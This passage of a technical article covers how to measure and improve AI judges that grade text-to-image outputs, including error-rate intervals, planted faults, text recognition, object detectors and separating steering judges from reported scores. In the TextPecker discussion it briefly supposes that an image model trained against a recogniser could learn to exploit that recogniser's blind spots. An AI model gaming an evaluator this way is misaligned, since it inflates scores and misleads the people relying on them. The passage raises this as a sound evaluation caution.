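If images meet 90% of their items, people have to label about 500 items (50 images with ten items each) to find 50 unmet ones. Separate estimates for five kinds of requirement would take about 2,500 items. The false-failure rate is easier to measure because the same 500 items include 450 met ones. If the judge fails 22 of those, the confidence interval for that rate is only 3% to 7%.

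A perfect result also needs an interval, because a judge that passes none of 50 unmet items could still have a false-pass rate of about 7%. These intervals assume independent errors, so they are too narrow when many faults come from the same few images.

Two judges should grade the same items, because only the items on which they differ show which one is better. Suppose judge A wrongly passes 15 of 50 unmet items and judge B wrongly passes 10, with six in common. A alone is wrong on nine items and B alone on four. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. This result is therefore too weak to decide which judge to use, even though A made 50% more errors than B.

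### Planting faults

A good image model fails few checklist items, so some kinds of fault may hardly appear in the sample. A developer can create more examples of these faults by taking images that people have judged correct and breaking one requirement in each, for example by adding a fourth pig or moving the clock to the right. The developer then knows the right answer in advance, although a person still has to confirm that the edit worked and changed nothing else.

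*TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of damaged written text on a large scale. Its software treats a Chinese character as a sequence of strokes, then deletes some strokes, swaps their positions or inserts strokes from other characters. It places the damaged characters on varied backgrounds, along with intact ones. The researchers needed these examples because models trained only on natural mistakes did poorly on kinds of damage they had not seen.

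Changing the question takes even less work. For a correct image of three pigs, the judge can be asked "Are there exactly four pigs?", and the right answer is no. Edited images are still needed, because a judge that relies on the fact that dogs usually have four legs may answer both "Does the dog have four legs?" and "Does the dog have five legs?" correctly for an ordinary dog, then miss a fifth leg when the image shows one.

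Planted faults may be easier or harder to see than the image model's own mistakes, so results on them should be reported in a separate column. The test should also include harmless edits, as in FOCUS, to show whether the judge reacts to the fault or to traces of editing.

### Repeating the test

A judge can give different verdicts on the same image, and an image model can produce different images for the same prompt. A test needs to measure both kinds of variation. Rerunning the judge on the same images isolates the variation in its verdicts, which may explain the 2.8-point difference between the two Gemini 3.1 Pro runs in KnowVis.

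*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates the noise in evaluations that use new images. With one image per prompt, the noise in a geometric-mean score was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt reduced it to 0.6 and 1.2 points. A two-point gain for FLUX.2-klein measured with one image per prompt could therefore easily be due to chance.

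Retesting takes much less work after a change of judge than after a change of image model. The developer can test a new judge on the existing images and human labels, but a new image model makes different mistakes, so retesting requires new images and labels. The original GenEval shows the risk of not retesting when image models change, since its detector agreed less with human judgment as they improved.

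### Text recognition for spelling

Text-recognition software can transcribe the words in an image without knowing what they should be. Ordinary code then compares the transcript with the request, often using

similarity = 1 − (letters to change, add or remove ÷ letters requested)

A sign that reads "COEFEE" instead of "COFFEE" has one wrong letter out of six, so its similarity is 0.83. For a requirement such as "the sign says COFFEE", only a similarity of 1 should count as a pass.

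Zhu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this check. Text-recognition tools and vision-language models often read a malformed letter as the one that would make sense, and they often ignore badly blurred or distorted text. Both specialist recognisers and leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did very poorly at detecting malformed characters. Earlier results showed that strong judges are comparatively good at checking text, but those tests mostly covered which characters were present, not whether each was properly formed.

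As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on 1.4 million samples to transcribe text and mark malformed characters. *WeGenBench* scored the same images with a recogniser of this kind and with ordinary text recognition. For all 18 model versions tested, ordinary recognition found a larger share of the requested characters. The gap was widest for Qwen-Image-2512, where ordinary recognition found 85% and the specialised recogniser found 68%. This pattern is consistent with ordinary tools correcting damaged letters as they read, but the comparison has no human transcripts to show which tool was right.

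Text recognition also causes false failures. The software may split one line of correct text into two, and a strict comparison then marks the sentence as wrong. *WeGenBench* joins the fragments in the order that best fits the request before measuring similarity. This removes many such errors and takes almost no extra computation.

### Detectors, crops and locations

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find, so code can count the boxes or compare their positions. Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, built a generation loop that gives most kinds of requirement their own check:

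- For counts, it uses the objects that a detector finds.
- For positions, it compares boxes and outlines, and adds estimated depth for requirements such as "behind".
- For attributes, it crops the image around the object, keeps some of the surroundings, and measures how well the crop matches a phrase such as "red cup".
- For exclusions, it searches for the forbidden object and requires that no valid detection remains.
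- For written words, it uses a separate text checker.

With FLUX.2-Klein-9B as the image model, EPIC raised the geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 for a single image to 71.5. RAISE, the strongest competing loop, reached 52.2 with the same image model and limit of 32 images or edits per prompt. EPIC also made fewer calls to a vision-language model, averaging 2.5 per prompt compared with 9.1 for RAISE.

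These results are impressive, but they measure the whole system rather than the tools alone. RAISE also uses visual tools in its checks. Unlike RAISE, EPIC keeps its checklist fixed and has rules for when to edit an image and when to start again. Either difference could account for much of the 19-point gap.

Detectors don't always count reliably. In Bhatnagar's check, a detector and a vision-language model both became unreliable above five objects. EPIC lets a vision-language model overrule its tools on some attributes, relations and scene requirements that keep failing, but never on counts. If the detector counts two overlapping pigs as one, the loop can therefore keep rejecting a correct image until its budget runs out. A safer design would have a person check the count when the detector and the judge disagree.

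Evidence for cropping and zooming is mixed. Mun and colleagues did not report the effect separately in their main comparison. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points in *CounterCount*, but cropping did not reliably help the medical judges. A crop makes a small object larger, but it doesn't stop a judge from answering from expectation, and it can remove the second object needed to answer a question about position. Cropping is most promising for colours, materials and small details, but it requires a detector pass and often another judge call per item.

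*MODUS* tests location as a separate check, which is rare. Choosing the best of four images by location confidence raised its unified model's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.82. Adding the model's answers to questions about the image raised the score to 0.84, but the paper doesn't report a result for the answers alone.

That is a small improvement for drawing four times as many images. It may also partly reflect the test, because GenEval grades with an object detector and so favours images whose objects are easy to locate. BAGEL, the model MODUS was built from, scored 0.86 without any such selection. When a loop has already drawn several images, location confidence makes sense as an extra signal that takes little compute, but this result doesn't justify drawing more images just to use it.

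### Letting the judge answer "uncertain"

Unlike ComfyClaw's judge, the verifier in OmniHarness can answer "uncertain", and it has to list evidence for its verdict on each criterion. Its instructions for checking intermediate steps are to answer "uncertain" if it can't inspect the evidence, and not to infer from the final image that an earlier step worked.

When Xu and colleagues removed all intermediate verification from their system, the number of complex text-to-image tasks it solved fell from nine out of ten to six. On complex tasks that started from an existing image, it fell from 21 out of 23 to 16. This supports checking a workflow before it finishes, but they did not test the third answer, "uncertain", on its own, so the results don't show whether it improves a verdict.

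Allowing a judge to answer "uncertain" helps most when it does so on items it would otherwise get wrong. In the invented 100-item table near the start, the judge made 14 errors. If it had answered "uncertain" on 12 items, including eight of those errors, a person who checked the 12 would remove more than half of the mistakes. If the judge had chosen the 12 at random, the person would remove only one or two. A test should therefore report how often the judge answers "uncertain" and its error rates on the remaining items.

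A checklist also needs a rule for items the judge is uncertain about. EPIC treats an uncertain requirement as not yet satisfied, so the image is sent back much as it would be after a "no". *WeGenBench* instructs its checklist judge to fail an item when the evidence is insufficient or clearly ambiguous. Both rules reduce false passes but increase false failures. Sending uncertain items to a person avoids that tradeoff. It also makes sense to pay for a panel of judges, or for the extra calls that MirageCheck needs, on these items.

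Requiring evidence makes errors easier to find, but the evidence can be wrong too. A judge that counts four legs on a five-legged dog can describe all four in detail without answering "uncertain." An "uncertain" option is more likely to help with hidden or blurred details than with errors caused by assumptions about how things usually look.

### Training a judge for the task

*WeGenBench* compares a vision-language model trained as a judge on written reviews by human experts with two approaches without this training. The trained judge comments on the image, deducts points for specific kinds of mismatch with the prompt and gives a score from 1 to 10. The other two approaches are VQAScore and a weighted checklist answered by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

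The first column of figures measures how well the method's scores separate the better image in a pair from the worse one, excluding pairs that either people or the method rated as ties. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The second column shows how often the method was right when it scored one image higher, and the third shows how closely its ranking of 16 image models matched people's ranking.

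| Method | Separating better from worse | Correct when it picks a winner | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge with deductions | 0.75 | 71% | 0.91 |
| Untrained checklist | 0.73 | 66% | 0.87 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 65% | 0.87 |

The trained judge did best on every measure, but its lead over the checklist was modest. The two methods also used different formats and judge models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. OmniVerifier and ImageRSI give clearer evidence that training helps, because in both the same model judged better after training and the loop's results also improved.

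Training a judge requires expert labels, and the final test requires a separate set of images. *WeGenBench* compared several saved versions of its judge with human scores and kept the closest match. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen version's score on those images is likely to be slightly too high because it was selected for doing well on them. Labels on new images give a fairer estimate.

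To grade appearance, *WeGenBench* compares each image with examples from a set of 180 that experts chose to represent six levels of quality. This gives it a fixed standard, which a comparison between two new images lacks. A structural fault, such as a deformed hand, limits the grade however attractive the image is. The method's rankings of image models correlated well with people's (0.83), but it scored only 0.63 on individual pairs of images, where 0.5 is guessing. It is therefore useful for choosing an image model but gives only weak evidence about which of two images looks better.

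### Keeping the reported score separate

The judge that guides a loop should not also supply the published result, because the loop keeps the images that this judge accepts. In the earlier example, where 40% of attempts are good, about two thirds of the accepted images are good, but the judge's own verdicts would put the figure at 100%.

*TextPecker* shows how easily one judge can end up both training and evaluating a model. Zhu and colleagues trained image models to raise their TextPecker scores, then used TextPecker to re-evaluate them on several benchmarks. The text in the images may well have improved, but a model that had learned to exploit the recogniser's blind spots would also have scored higher.

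*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, to help check whether a gain depends on one judge. The second judge also answers four yes/no questions about visual styles that nobody requested. These questions can reveal habits a system has picked up from its critic, which a checklist written from the prompt would miss.

A second judge may still share the first one's blind spots, so some final images need human labels. Those labels also make it possible to correct the external evaluator's score:

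true share of items met = (reported share − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-failure rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a checklist judge reports that images meet 82% of items. If it passes 30% of unmet items and fails 5% of met ones, the corrected share is 80%. But if the 30% was measured on only 50 unmet items, the true false-pass rate could be from 19% to 44%, which puts the true share of met items between 75% and 83%. For a weaker system with a reported share of 56%, the same uncertainty gives a range of 24% to 49%. The error rates must be measured on final images, because faults in first drafts may be easier to detect.

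Developers also have to keep the external evaluator out of development. If they use its verdicts to generate advice for the loop, as ImageRSI did, or keep adjusting the system until the evaluator scores it higher, the evaluator gradually becomes another steering judge.

### Matching checks to requirements

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of requirement, but developers should change it wherever tests of their own loop show a different pattern of errors.

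| Requirement | Suitable check | When a person should look |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Text recognition, with code comparing the transcript | Lettering is stylised, blurred or malformed |
| Up to five objects | Detector and an open question such as "How many?" | The two counts differ |
| More than five objects | Detector, as a rough guide | The exact number matters |
| Position | Boxes, with estimated depth for "behind" or "in front" | Objects overlap, or "left" could have two meanings |
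| Colour or material | Direct question about a crop | The answer is "uncertain" or the case is borderline |
| Something absent | Detector search for the forbidden object | It could be small or partly hidden |
| Anatomy or an unusual number of parts | Open count on a crop | Hands or limbs are prominent, or the request is unusual |
| Physical realism and appearance | Comparison with chosen examples | Before anyone publishes or relies on the image |
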